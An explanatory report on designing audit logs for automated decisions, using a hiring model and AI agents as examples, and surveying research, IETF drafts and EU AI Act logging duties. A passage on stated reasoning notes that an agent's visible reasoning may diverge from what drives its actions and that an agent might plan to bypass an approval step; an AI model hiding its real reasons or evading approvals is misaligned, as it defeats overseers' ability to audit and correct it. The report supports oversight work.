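# Logging automated decisions for audit when several parties with conflicting interests rely on the record

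## What a decision log is and who relies on it

A decision log is a time-ordered collection of records about an automated system's decisions, created by the system and the people around it. Each record describes one decision, action, approval or change to the system. Organisations keep these logs for systems that rank job applicants, approve loans or remove posts from online platforms, and for AI agents that send messages and make payments on someone's behalf. People mostly consult the log after something has gone wrong, and they are often in dispute with the organisation that kept it.

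An employer that receives 100,000 job applications a year might screen them with a scoring model from a software company. The employer is the operator (the "deployer" in EU law), the organisation that runs the system and usually holds its log. The software company is the supplier (the "provider" in EU law). The employer's recruitment software sends each application to the model and gets back a score. A low score leads to a rejection unless a recruiter overrides it, and a recruiter can also reject someone the model scored highly. At about 400 applications each working day, nobody at the employer will remember a particular one when the rejected applicant asks for a reason six months later, so the employer needs the log to answer. The supplier may want the same log to show that the employer misused the model. A regulator may want it to test for discrimination, an insurer to decide whether its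 policy covers a claim, and a court to settle who pays.

Organisations often run systems that others have built. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 practitioners in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems, some of them for hiring. 32% said that an outside organisation had built a custom system for them, and 30% named commercial multi-purpose products. The survey's framework separates records *from* a system, which describe how it actually ran, and records *about* a system, which describe how people commissioned, built and supervised it. For the hiring system, the first kind includes the score, the time and the recruiter's override, and the second includes the purchase contract and the recruiters' training manual. A decision log holds mostly records from the system, but it also needs the approvals and version changes that explain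 why the system ran as it did on a given day.

### Debugging logs, model cards and live monitoring

Most software logs are written for engineers. A debugging log for the scoring model might show that a request arrived at 10:42, took 80 milliseconds and ended without an error. Engineers can use this to find faults, but it doesn't record what an applicant's lawyer needs to know, such as which version of the model scored her client, what cut-off the employer had set that week, or whether a recruiter looked at the application.

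*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same gap in the tools developers use to track their models. These tools log settings, datasets and code versions in detail, but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was live, what instructions it had and who had approved it. In many current deployments, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes an audit trail, a chronological record that links technical events to approvals and waivers. The trail is tamper-evident, meaning that readers can detect later changes or deletions, although it does not prevent them.

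The records are scattered because organisations built them for their own use. When Chappidi and colleagues asked why organisations kept records, 74% of respondents named monitoring or improving the system's performance, and 65% named checking that it worked or finding bugs. Organisations may only later add what outsiders need.

A model card is a short document that a developer issues with a model, setting out the model's intended uses, test results and limits. It describes the model at release. The card for the hiring model might report equal accuracy for men and women on a test set in January, but it cannot show what happened to one woman's application in June, after the employer had raised the cut-off.

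Live monitoring is closer to a decision log, since dashboards and filters watch individual events, and a filter can stop a harmful one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers the objection that stopping harm matters more than examining it afterwards, and replies that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one still needs a trace, and a human override still needs a record of where it came from. The same system can both monitor and log. The paper describes a filter that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect and writes signed records, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. This suggests that speed is a weak reason to monitor without logging, although some of the researchers behind the paper built the filter, and nobody outside the group has yet replicated the result.

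### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The usual reason for keeping a decision log is accountability, a word often used loosely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. In the hiring example, the employer is an actor and the regulator is a forum. The employer hands over its records, and the regulator asks why recruiters stopped overriding low scores in March. If the answer is poor, the regulator fines the employer or orders it to change the process.

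Bovens insists on the last element, the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be formal punishments, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot fine anyone but still wins redress. Transparency alone is therefore not enough. If an employer publishes its rejection rates on a website, no particular forum has to examine them, and the employer need not answer questions about them. Both Bovens and the later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* place accountability after the decision has been made, which is why it relies so heavily on records.

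Nian and colleagues add two related terms. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish what it did. They divide it into five conditions, which range from whether the log shows what happened to whether anyone can trust it. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing the system's conduct from that evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. Their definition of accountability requires only that an auditor be able to reach a finding. Under Bovens's more demanding definition, the applicant could have a perfect reconstruction of her rejection and still lack accountability because she had nobody to take it to.

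Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This seems right for the system's conduct, but it is too strong for the operator, because a forum can punish an organisation for having kept no records.

Bovens describes two problems that affect any shared log. The problem of many eyes is that one actor faces several forums, each wanting different information and applying different standards. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, make the same observation about automated decisions, where developers, regulators, courts and the people decided about may all be owed an account. For example, a regulator compares rejection rates across thousands of applicants, while a court may need to examine only one applicant's case. The problem of many hands is that the forum sees an outcome and cannot tell who produced it. A wrongful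 rejection may come from the supplier's training data, the employer's cut-off or a recruiter who acted too quickly, and each party has a reason to blame the others.

### What each party wants from the hiring log

The table below lists these interests for the hiring example. Its entries are inferences from each party's position, not survey findings. The recruiter has a separate row because an employee's interests can differ from the employer's.

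| Party | Wants in the record | Wants hidden | Could gain by altering or omitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (operator) | Proof that it followed its procedure and that a human could intervene | Internal warnings, patterns in overrides, earlier complaints | Backdating a human review; dropping overrides that favoured one group |
| Recruiter | Proof of having followed instructions | How little time each review took | Changing entries to meet performance targets |
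| Supplier | The version it delivered, its instructions for use, the employer's settings | Model internals, training data, error rates at other customers | Leaving out a silent update or a known defect, so that the employer's settings take the blame |
| Applicant (affected person) | The data about her, the reasons for rejection, whether a person looked | Health, family and address details; previous rejections | Adding a qualification after the event; removing an unfavourable entry |
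| Regulator | Outcomes by group, rule changes, who approved them | Complainants' names, its lines of inquiry | Asking for too little, where a full record would embarrass an earlier clearance |
| Insurer | Whether the employer met the policy's conditions, and when it learned of the problem | How it prices risk and assesses claims | Pointing to a gap in the log as a ground for refusing to pay |
| Court | Evidence whose origin the parties can test | Material under a confidentiality order | Nothing from the outcome, though selective excerpts would shorten the case |

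The regulator, insurer and court rarely have write access to the log, so they influence it through what they ask for and how they treat gaps. The employer, the recruiter and the supplier can change what it contains. The applicant can change it only through the data she submits and any right she has to correct or erase that data.

### Where the interests collide

An employer's log can be used as evidence against it. An opposing lawyer can quote any override that a recruiter records, so a sparse log protects the employer unless a court or other reviewing body treats the gaps as a fault. The closest thing to evidence of this pressure is a survey by Chappidi and colleagues. In it, 16% said that their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to record, and 23 of the 100 respondents reported that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described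 colleagues who made mass changes to data to fit their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. This is a single anonymous remark, and the respondents came from an online panel and mostly had five years' experience or less, so the survey can't show how often organisations doctor their logs. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. Still, the remark describes a problem for anyone designing a log, because the people who altered the data had ordinary access and a modest personal motive, and their changes were temporary.

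The applicant's interests also conflict with the supplier's. She wants to know why she scored 41 out of 100. The supplier replies that explaining the score would reveal which features its model uses and how it weighs them, which competitors would pay to know. Ojewale and colleagues propose a partial solution for companies that will not share raw logs. Each company publishes a signed reference to its own record, with a few harmless fields such as the model version, so that an auditor can check that two companies' records match without reading the confidential parts. This would let the applicant's auditor confirm which model scored her, but it would not explain her score.

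*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes from legal and technical writing the distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives the reasons that make it acceptable. The employer can often justify a rejection without examining the model, for instance by pointing to a required licence that the applicant lacks. If the score was the only ground, the employer cannot do this because it has no other reason to give. How far the law then entitles the applicant to examine the model depends on the jurisdiction and the kind of decision.

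The applicant's own interests in a fair audit and in privacy also conflict. To find out whether the model disadvantages disabled people, an auditor needs to know which applicants are disabled and what happened to each. To replay a decision by running the same model version on the same inputs, the auditor needs the original application. A log that allows both will hold half a million applications after five years, with intimate facts about people who mostly did not get the job. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They list redaction and controlled access among the possible answers, but say they have not established which of these would keep the record good enough for an audit. Practitioners seem less worried, as only 18% of those Chappidi and colleagues surveyed agreed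 that the possible re-use of data was a concern for their record-keeping.

### Several principals and one log

In the simplest principal-agent model, a principal engages an agent to act for it and, since it cannot watch everything, rewards or punishes the agent according to what it can observe. Economists call it common agency when several principals do this to the same agent at once, each for its own ends. The agent responds to the combined pressure, and the result can be worse for the principals together than terms they might have agreed among themselves. The employer is in much the same position when it keeps the log. The regulator may fine it for missing records, the supplier's contract may penalise it for disclosing too much, and the insurer may hold an admission against it. The employer therefore has reason to keep whatever log minimises its total losses, and such a log may suit nobody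 else.

Bovens points out that a forum need not be a principal in the economists' sense; no court engaged the employer to screen applicants, for example. For a decision log, it is more useful to define a principal broadly, as any party for whom the system acts or to whom those running it must answer. Each of these parties must decide whether to believe the log. The employer's own staff run the software and guard the database, which leads the employer to trust the log and the applicant to distrust it.

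Better software checks will not resolve the disagreement between these parties. Brandes took three synthetic decision records, made 164 variants with one defect each, and ran an automatic check of their format. The check caught every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. A well-formed record with false contents passed that check and three others. Brandes also relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that if only the audited party writes the record, nobody can establish from the record that it is complete. Tamper-evidence does not change this, because it protects only what somebody wrote down.

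*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats an operator's claim as auditable only if it comes with a stated policy and version, the actions and period it covers, a rule for deciding whether it holds, and the necessary records from named writers. Suppose the employer claims that a recruiter reviewed every rejection last year. One authenticated rejection without a review contradicts the claim. To support it, an auditor needs a review for each rejection in the log and evidence that no rejections are missing from the log. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The claim will often be undecidable when the employer can offer only its own log, however carefully it kept that log.

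Omissions are easier to detect when a second party keeps its own log. If the supplier billed for 100,000 scores and the employer's log contains 99,400 applications, comparing the two reveals 600 missing entries that the employer's log alone would not show. The supplier has no reason to leave scores out, because it wants payment for every one. Agreement between the two logs is weaker evidence for the applicant when both companies would gain from the same omission, for example if the model mis-scored the missing applications because of a defect both knew about.

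## Choosing what each record contains

To find its 600 missing entries, the employer needs an application number that appears both in its own log and in the supplier's. It needs much more information to answer the rejected applicant, and it cannot add fields to old records after she complains. A team designing a decision log should therefore list the questions an audit must answer, then choose the fields needed to answer them. Answering "Did a recruiter look at this application before we rejected it?" requires the reviewer, the time of review and the time of rejection. Answering "Did we use the same cut-off for everyone that week?" requires the cut-off in force at each decision. The aim is a decision process that others can examine through its records, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh call reviewability. Several parties will examine these records, so engineers who draw up the list of questions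 alone will probably miss some that a regulator or an applicant's lawyer would ask.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

Nian and colleagues define an audit finding as having five parts: the action under audit, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different condition, which has two measures.

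| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each action in the log |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases that the log shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
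| Policy checkability | Did the system comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the log can decide. Audit detection latency: time between a violation and the moment the log can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with the whole chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average number of links the log preserves |
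| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed records). Verification cost: time needed to check the whole log |

Coverage rate and record fidelity, the two measures of recoverability, detect different failures. The employer's log is missing 600 of its 100,000 applications, so its coverage rate is 99.4%. Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a decision (the input, model version, score, cut-off and outcome), but the log keeps only the score and outcome. Record fidelity is then 2/5, or 40%. The 600 missing applications don't lower that figure, because it is averaged only over logged actions. An employer that reported only coverage would seem to have an excellent log, even though an auditor couldn't reconstruct any decision from it.

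The coverage rate is also hard to measure because its denominator includes every relevant action, logged or not. Engineers can measure coverage before launch by submitting a known number of test applications, but after launch the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the supplier's invoices.

Lifecycle coverage is how much of the path to a decision the log shows. Suppose the recruitment software fails to read the applicant's CV, falls back on a simpler reader that drops her second page, and sends the rest to the model. If the log shows only the final scoring, the result looks like an ordinary low score. Nian and colleagues found that current tools for tracing AI agents rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers as identifiable phases. Gap burden matters here because a log that shows 90% of phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

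For responsibility, the measures count the links from the component that carried out the action back to whoever started it. The applicant's rejection might run from the scoring service to the recruitment software, then to the hiring manager who set the rule, and then to the employer. A log that preserves only the first two links has a chain depth of two and no complete chain. Incomplete chains are common, and even the filter that some of the researchers built captured the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain above them. When several components shape a result together, as the CV reader and the model do here, the auditor needs a map of which component influenced which.

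Integrity is weakest at level 0, an unprotected database. It is stronger in an append-only log, stronger again when records are linked by hashes (short codes computed from data, which change if the data change), and strongest when records are signed. The other four conditions depend on integrity, because a complete record is of little use if somebody could have rewritten it.

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when seven of these ten measures meet thresholds that the operator sets for its own deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, only describe how good or how burdensome the audit is. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not yet measured all five conditions together on a deployed system. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a log than for deciding whether a log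 is adequate. Averages are also a poor guide when the party keeping the log has something to hide. A coverage rate of 99.4% is alarming if the 600 missing records belong to the 600 applicants who complained, though it would be reassuring if the gaps fell at random.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Policy checkability most directly affects the choice of fields. Nian and colleagues limit it to structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", which a program can check from recorded facts. Checking such a rule against a log gives one of three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable because the log lacks a necessary field.

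They state this formally as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *S* be the set of steps whose records could help decide it. For a rule about approvals, *S* includes the approval step as well as the action itself. If some field in *F* is missing from the records of every step in *S*, the rule is undecidable, because the auditor needs every field in *F* and can get them only from the combined records of the steps in *S*.

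The researchers say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. It matters in practice because a log's format applies to every record. If the format has no place for a recruiter's review, the employer cannot show that it reviewed any of its 100,000 applications, and logging ten times as many events in the same format would not help. No one can add the missing fact later unless it left a trace elsewhere.

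Some rules combine several requirements, such as "reject only applicants who score below the cut-off and whose file a recruiter has reviewed". A log without a review field can prove that the employer broke this rule by rejecting someone who scored above the cut-off, but it can never prove that the employer followed it. Designers can avoid this problem by splitting compound rules into single requirements before they list the fields for each.

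Many obligations, such as "Give disabled applicants fair consideration", call for judgement, so no field can show mechanically whether they were met. The log can still record the facts on which someone bases that judgement.

### Approvals, waivers and changes as events

Some facts an auditor needs are not tied to any single decision. When the hiring manager raised the cut-off on 3 June, that one change affected thousands of applicants. Ojewale and colleagues treat such acts as separate events and distinguish three kinds that people write. An approval allows something to happen, for example putting a model version into use. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation here means a person's statement that something is true, such as that testing is complete. Each includes the name of the person who decided, the reason, the systems covered,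 any conditions, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

Waivers are easy to overlook. Suppose the employer normally requires a second recruiter to confirm rejections, but suspends that step for two weeks during a seasonal rush. Unless the waiver is recorded, every rejection in those weeks looks like a breach. The auditor also needs the record to check whether the person who signed it had the authority to do so, and whether recruiters kept skipping the step after the waiver expired.

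Software records the other events when a team deploys a new model, extends it to more users or changes its settings. For systems built on language models, the settings include the prompt template, the parameters that control how the model generates text, the documents it can search and any safety filters. Ojewale and colleagues treat each of these as an asset with its own version number. Every event has the same few core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own requirements, such as approval before any deployment.

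This arrangement saves space, because a decision record can refer to "settings version 12" without repeating every setting. But if the event that introduced version 12 goes missing, an auditor can no longer tell which cut-off applied to the decisions that refer to it. Copying the most contested values, such as the cut-off, into each decision record prevents this and adds only a few bytes.

Nian and colleagues object that this scheme covers a model from training to monitoring but omits what an agent does while it runs, such as calling tools, retrying and passing work to other agents. The two approaches are reasonably compatible, and an employer using an agent needs both.

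### Four record types for AI agents

Suppose the employer replaces its fixed screening process with an AI agent. A recruiter tells the agent to screen applications for a warehouse job. The agent calls the supplier's scoring service and hands the rejection emails to a second agent. No single organisation sees all of this. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each participant record its own part, using four types of record:

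- An interaction record holds what passed between a person and the agent, such as the recruiter's instruction, the agent's reply or a person's approval. It also covers conversation between agents.
- An action record describes something the agent did to another system, such as requesting a score. The record comes from the boundary where the action took effect, so the scoring service records the request it received, whatever the agent reports having sent.
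- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and with what limits. The first agent might allow the second to send email for 30 minutes and do nothing else.
- An authorization transition record captures a change in permissions, with the state before, the state after and the cause. Read in order, these records show what the agent was allowed to do at any given moment.

The last type matters because an agent's authority can change during a task. If the agent rejected an applicant at 10:01 and at 10:02 the recruiter gave it permission to reject people, a log that stores only current permissions would make the rejection look authorised.

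A shared trace identifier links the records. When the recruiter gives the instruction, her software creates an identifier, such as "trace-88", and writes it into the interaction record. The agent includes this identifier in its request to the scoring service, along with the number of the event that prompted the request. The service copies both into its own record, and so does every later participant. An auditor can then collect the records from each organisation, select those marked "trace-88", and follow the event numbers back from the rejection email to the recruiter's instruction. No central system has to match the records. Existing web standards for tracing requests between services are a starting point, but they would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions.

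The scheme works only if everyone passes the identifier on. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened or operators who collude across all the roles. The identifier also reduces privacy because it lets the services link a person's activity and reveals the size and shape of the employer's process. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services where nobody needs to match the records, or encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it.

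These record types come from a draft submitted in May 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. A revised version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, followed in September. Both are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Among other proposals, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's sessions and messages, which Kuehlewind and Birkholz name as their main candidate for interaction records between users and agents. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a package of evidence for regulators to inspect. Hood (2026) proposes that the log's operator, rather than the agent, sign the entries, and Emirdag (2026) proposes that an independent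 party hold them. An employer buying software today cannot assume that any of these will become the standard, so it should make sure it can export its records in a documented format.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, from CyberSecAI, adds a useful field that states whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written before the rejection email went out can show that the software first checked for a recruiter's review. An entry written afterwards can show that a review existed, but not that the software would have held back the email without it. For actions with outside effects in high-risk systems, Sharif requires an entry before the action and expects another after it.

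### A record for one rejected applicant

The table below shows a full record, with invented values, for the applicant who scored 41. The supplier's model in this example is a language model that receives a prompt along with the application. The employer's software writes the record just before it sends the rejection.

| Field | Value | What an auditor can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Record and trace numbers | rec-48213; trace-88 | Finding the matching record at the supplier |
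| Time and stage | 12 June 2026, 14:10 UTC; before the email | Putting events in order |
| Recorder | Employer's recruitment software, version 6.1 | Knowing whose account this is |
| Input | Hash 9f3c…; copy in a restricted store | Checking what the model received; replaying the decision |
| Model version | Screening model 4.2 | Testing the right model |
| Prompt and generation settings | Prompt 17; settings 3 | Replaying the decision under the same conditions |
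| Score | 41 out of 100 | Comparing outcomes between groups |
| Threshold | 50; settings version 12 | Checking that everyone faced the same cut-off |
| Rule applied | R3: reject below the threshold unless a recruiter overrides | Checking the outcome against the policy |
| Human override | None; recruiter 17 reviewed the file at 14:05 and kept the result | Establishing whether a person intervened |
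| Reason | Applicant lacks the required forklift licence | Assessing the recruiter's judgement |
| Outcome | Reject; send email | Establishing what the employer decided |
| Delegation chain | Employer; hiring manager; recruitment software; scoring service | Tracing responsibility |
| Integrity data | Hash of the previous record; signature | Detecting later changes |

The input field should identify what the model received, which may differ from what the applicant sent if the software dropped a page. A hash can verify a saved copy of the application but cannot be used to rebuild it, so an employer that keeps only the hash cannot replay the decision. Sharif's format excludes raw inputs from the log, and operators who need them are meant to store them in a separate system with its own access controls. The employer can then delete the application and the log entry at different times.

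The record above shows that the employer complied with the rule "a recruiter must consider overriding every low score before the employer sends a rejection", because recruiter 17 reviewed the file at 14:05 and the software wrote its entry at 14:10. If the override field contained "none; no review", the record would show a violation. If the designer removes the field from the format, the auditor cannot tell whether the employer complied for any applicant, unless another system recorded the review. She can still confirm that 41 is below 50 and that the employer applied rule R3 to this applicant, but not whether a person reviewed the file, which may be what the applicant disputes.

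The same omission also makes the records of successful applicants ambiguous. If another applicant scored 41 and reached the interview, the auditor cannot tell whether a recruiter overrode the score or the software broke the rule. Nor could anyone use these records to check whether recruiters favoured one group.

A record can conform to a published format and still lack information an audit may need. Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, but the human override, the model's identifier and the input hash are all optional. An employer could fill in every mandatory field and still be unable to say which model scored an applicant.

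### How much to log

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out fields like these. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. At that size, 100,000 decisions a year would take up 6.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A platform that moderates ten million posts a day would need 640 gigabytes daily, so it has reason to shorten its records, but it should still keep every field that its rules require.

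Recording more detail can make a log harder to use. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of records, which people can use only with tools that filter and summarise them. If an agent logs every internal step, a single permission change may be lost among thousands of routine file reads. Privacy is a stronger reason to record less, because an employee could misuse any additional field about an applicant, or a thief could steal it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favouring metadata over raw text, and logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records kept under stricter control.

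Keeping a full record of only one decision in a hundred would reduce all three burdens. Such a sample is enough to estimate average error rates, but it cannot show that recruiters reviewed every rejection, and any given applicant would have a 99% chance of finding no record of her own case. For decisions that affect individuals, logging a few fields for every decision is better than logging many fields for a few decisions. The rules determine which fields to keep. A designer can test the choice before launch by deleting each field in turn from a set of test records and noting which rules can no longer be checked. A field is a candidate for deletion if removing it affects no rule, no replay and no foreseeable question from an outside party. This test can miss fields that are needed later, because a new law or an unexpected dispute can raise a question that nobody listed.

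Sparse logs also make it hard to tell whether something did not happen or was not recorded. An empty override field might mean that no recruiter looked at the file, or that the software failed to save the review. Nian and colleagues recognise the same ambiguity for whole phases of a process and treat it as an open problem, which explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help to resolve. Designers can require the recorder to write "none" where nothing happened, so that a blank always indicates a fault. Sharif requires an agent that resumes after a crash to insert a record of the gap, and recommends closing each session with a count of its records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest recording when technical evidence about the running software is absent, since the absence may itself interest an auditor. These conventions expose accidental gaps but do much less against a recorder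 that deliberately writes "none" when something did happen.

### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Language models can also generate explanations for their outputs and actions. The screening model might return its score with the sentence "limited experience of supervising staff", and an agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it acts. This text can be logged, but it may not be the actual reason for the decision.

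The reasons a model writes may not be what produced the score. The IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a slide presentation on agent records, lists among the problems to solve an agent whose visible reasoning diverges from the reasoning behind its actions. The presentation treats this as a premise for the design and does not measure how often it happens. Ojewale and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in models' step-by-step reasoning. Nian and colleagues, drawing on 2026 research by Zhao, point out a related gap in agent traces, which show what each step did but not which earlier information it relied on. An employer can't learn from these sources how often its own model's reasons mislead, but because they may, it should not offer them as proof of why it rejected someone.

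Stated reasoning is still useful as evidence. If the recruiter read the sentence about supervising staff before confirming the rejection, it may have influenced her, and the log should show that she saw it. If the application lists six years as a supervisor, the sentence reveals an error that would not be visible from the score alone. If an agent writes that it intends to bypass an approval step, investigators have a lead, though the absence of such a statement does not show that an agent is innocent.

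Sharif's format stores an optional hash of the model's reasoning but not the text. The hash can later show that a saved copy is unchanged, but not that the explanation is true. The text belongs in a field labelled as the model's own account, separate from the rule applied and the recruiter's reason. An auditor can test that account by replaying the decision with one detail changed. If she adds ten years of supervising staff to the application and the score stays at 41, the stated reason probably did not determine the score.

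## What laws and control standards require

Few laws specify which fields an organisation must record. More often they specify who must keep a log, for how long, and which authority can ask to see it. How long matters because even a complete log is useless to the rejected applicant if the employer has deleted it by the time she complains. Control standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice or because a customer insists, cover protecting the log from the people who use it.

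### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires logging for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including hiring, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. Others are in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

None of the logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a general pause. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments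 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the regulation did not change the wording of the logging articles.

Article 12 is mainly a rule about design. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and those events must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
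- helping the supplier with post-market monitoring, which means collecting experience from customers to find faults that need correcting;
- helping the operator to monitor the system in use, as Article 26(5) requires.

If the employer has reason to think the hiring model presents such a risk, it must tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) and stop using the model. The employer would struggle to notice a discriminatory pattern without recorded scores. But Article 12 does not list the score, the cut-off or the recruiter's decision as fields to log, and a supplier might try to satisfy it with error reports and weekly averages. The article's three purposes for logging do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected.

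The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification. Such a system might compare faces from a railway station's cameras with a database of wanted people. Its log must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor can therefore find out who confirmed an identification, whereas the Act leaves open whether a hiring log names the recruiter. But the list requires input data only for matches, and if the operator saves no other input data, nobody can use the log to work out how often the system missed someone it should have found.

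Article 19 requires suppliers, and Article 26(6) requires operators, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can change that period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with their financial-services records.

The applicant who asks for a reason six months after her rejection could learn that the employer deleted her record the day before. The employer would have to defend six months as appropriate for a hiring system, and a regulator might disagree, but the Act does not set a longer minimum. Article 18 requires the supplier to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. In the second year, a regulator could read how the supplier tested model 4.2 but find none of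 the scores the model gave applicants.

The meaning of "under their control" is also open to dispute. If the supplier hosts the model, it probably controls the scoring log, while the employer controls the recruitment software that stores cut-offs and overrides. The Act does not define control, so each company's duties will often depend on the contract between them. The employer could also argue that an override typed into separate recruitment software is not a log that the AI system generated. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but doesn't expressly require a record of the override.

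An employer can take on the supplier's duties without intending to. Under Article 25, a company counts as the supplier if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. An employer that builds its own screening tool from a general chatbot would probably meet the last condition, and would then have to design the logging as well as keep the logs.

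Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that installs the hiring model in 2026 and does not change its design would have no logging duty under the Act in 2029. If the employer claims this exemption, the record of version changes becomes the main evidence for or against the claim.

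### Whether the Act requires tamper-evidence

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention hashes, signatures, append-only storage or any other means of detecting changes to the logs. An unprotected database, the lowest of the four levels of integrity that Nian and colleagues define, could therefore satisfy the articles' wording.

Article 15 comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. A lawyer could read this as protecting a built-in log from hackers, but an employer that edits its own log is not an unauthorised third party.

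A duty to keep a log seems to imply a duty to keep it unaltered. That reading would let a regulator punish an employer caught rewriting records, but it wouldn't help anyone detect the rewriting. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, which could settle whether the duty includes keeping the log unaltered, and the technical standards could require more than the Act does.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

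Companies can comply with Article 12 in any way that works, but following a harmonised standard makes compliance easier to show. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write these standards. The European Commission then reviews them and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a standard is then presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

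The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technology of logging. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division of work to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice.

The public contents page of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, lists three groups of triggers for logging. The first group occurs during operation and includes software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. The second comes from automated monitoring and includes unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift, which is a gradual change in how a model performs. The third comes from human oversight and would presumably include a recruiter's override.

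The draft separates required from recommended information. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, mentions error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. An engineer could use these fields to discover that the CV reader had dropped the applicant's second page, but they would be less useful to a lawyer asking why the hiring manager chose a cut-off of 50.

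Another clause covers access to logs for "AI users", "AI providers" and third parties. The standard defines an AI user as an organisation or entity that uses AI products or services, which describes the employer, so the rejected applicant would probably have to ask as a third party. According to VDE, third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. A regulator or audit firm could give that guarantee far more easily than an unemployed warehouse worker.

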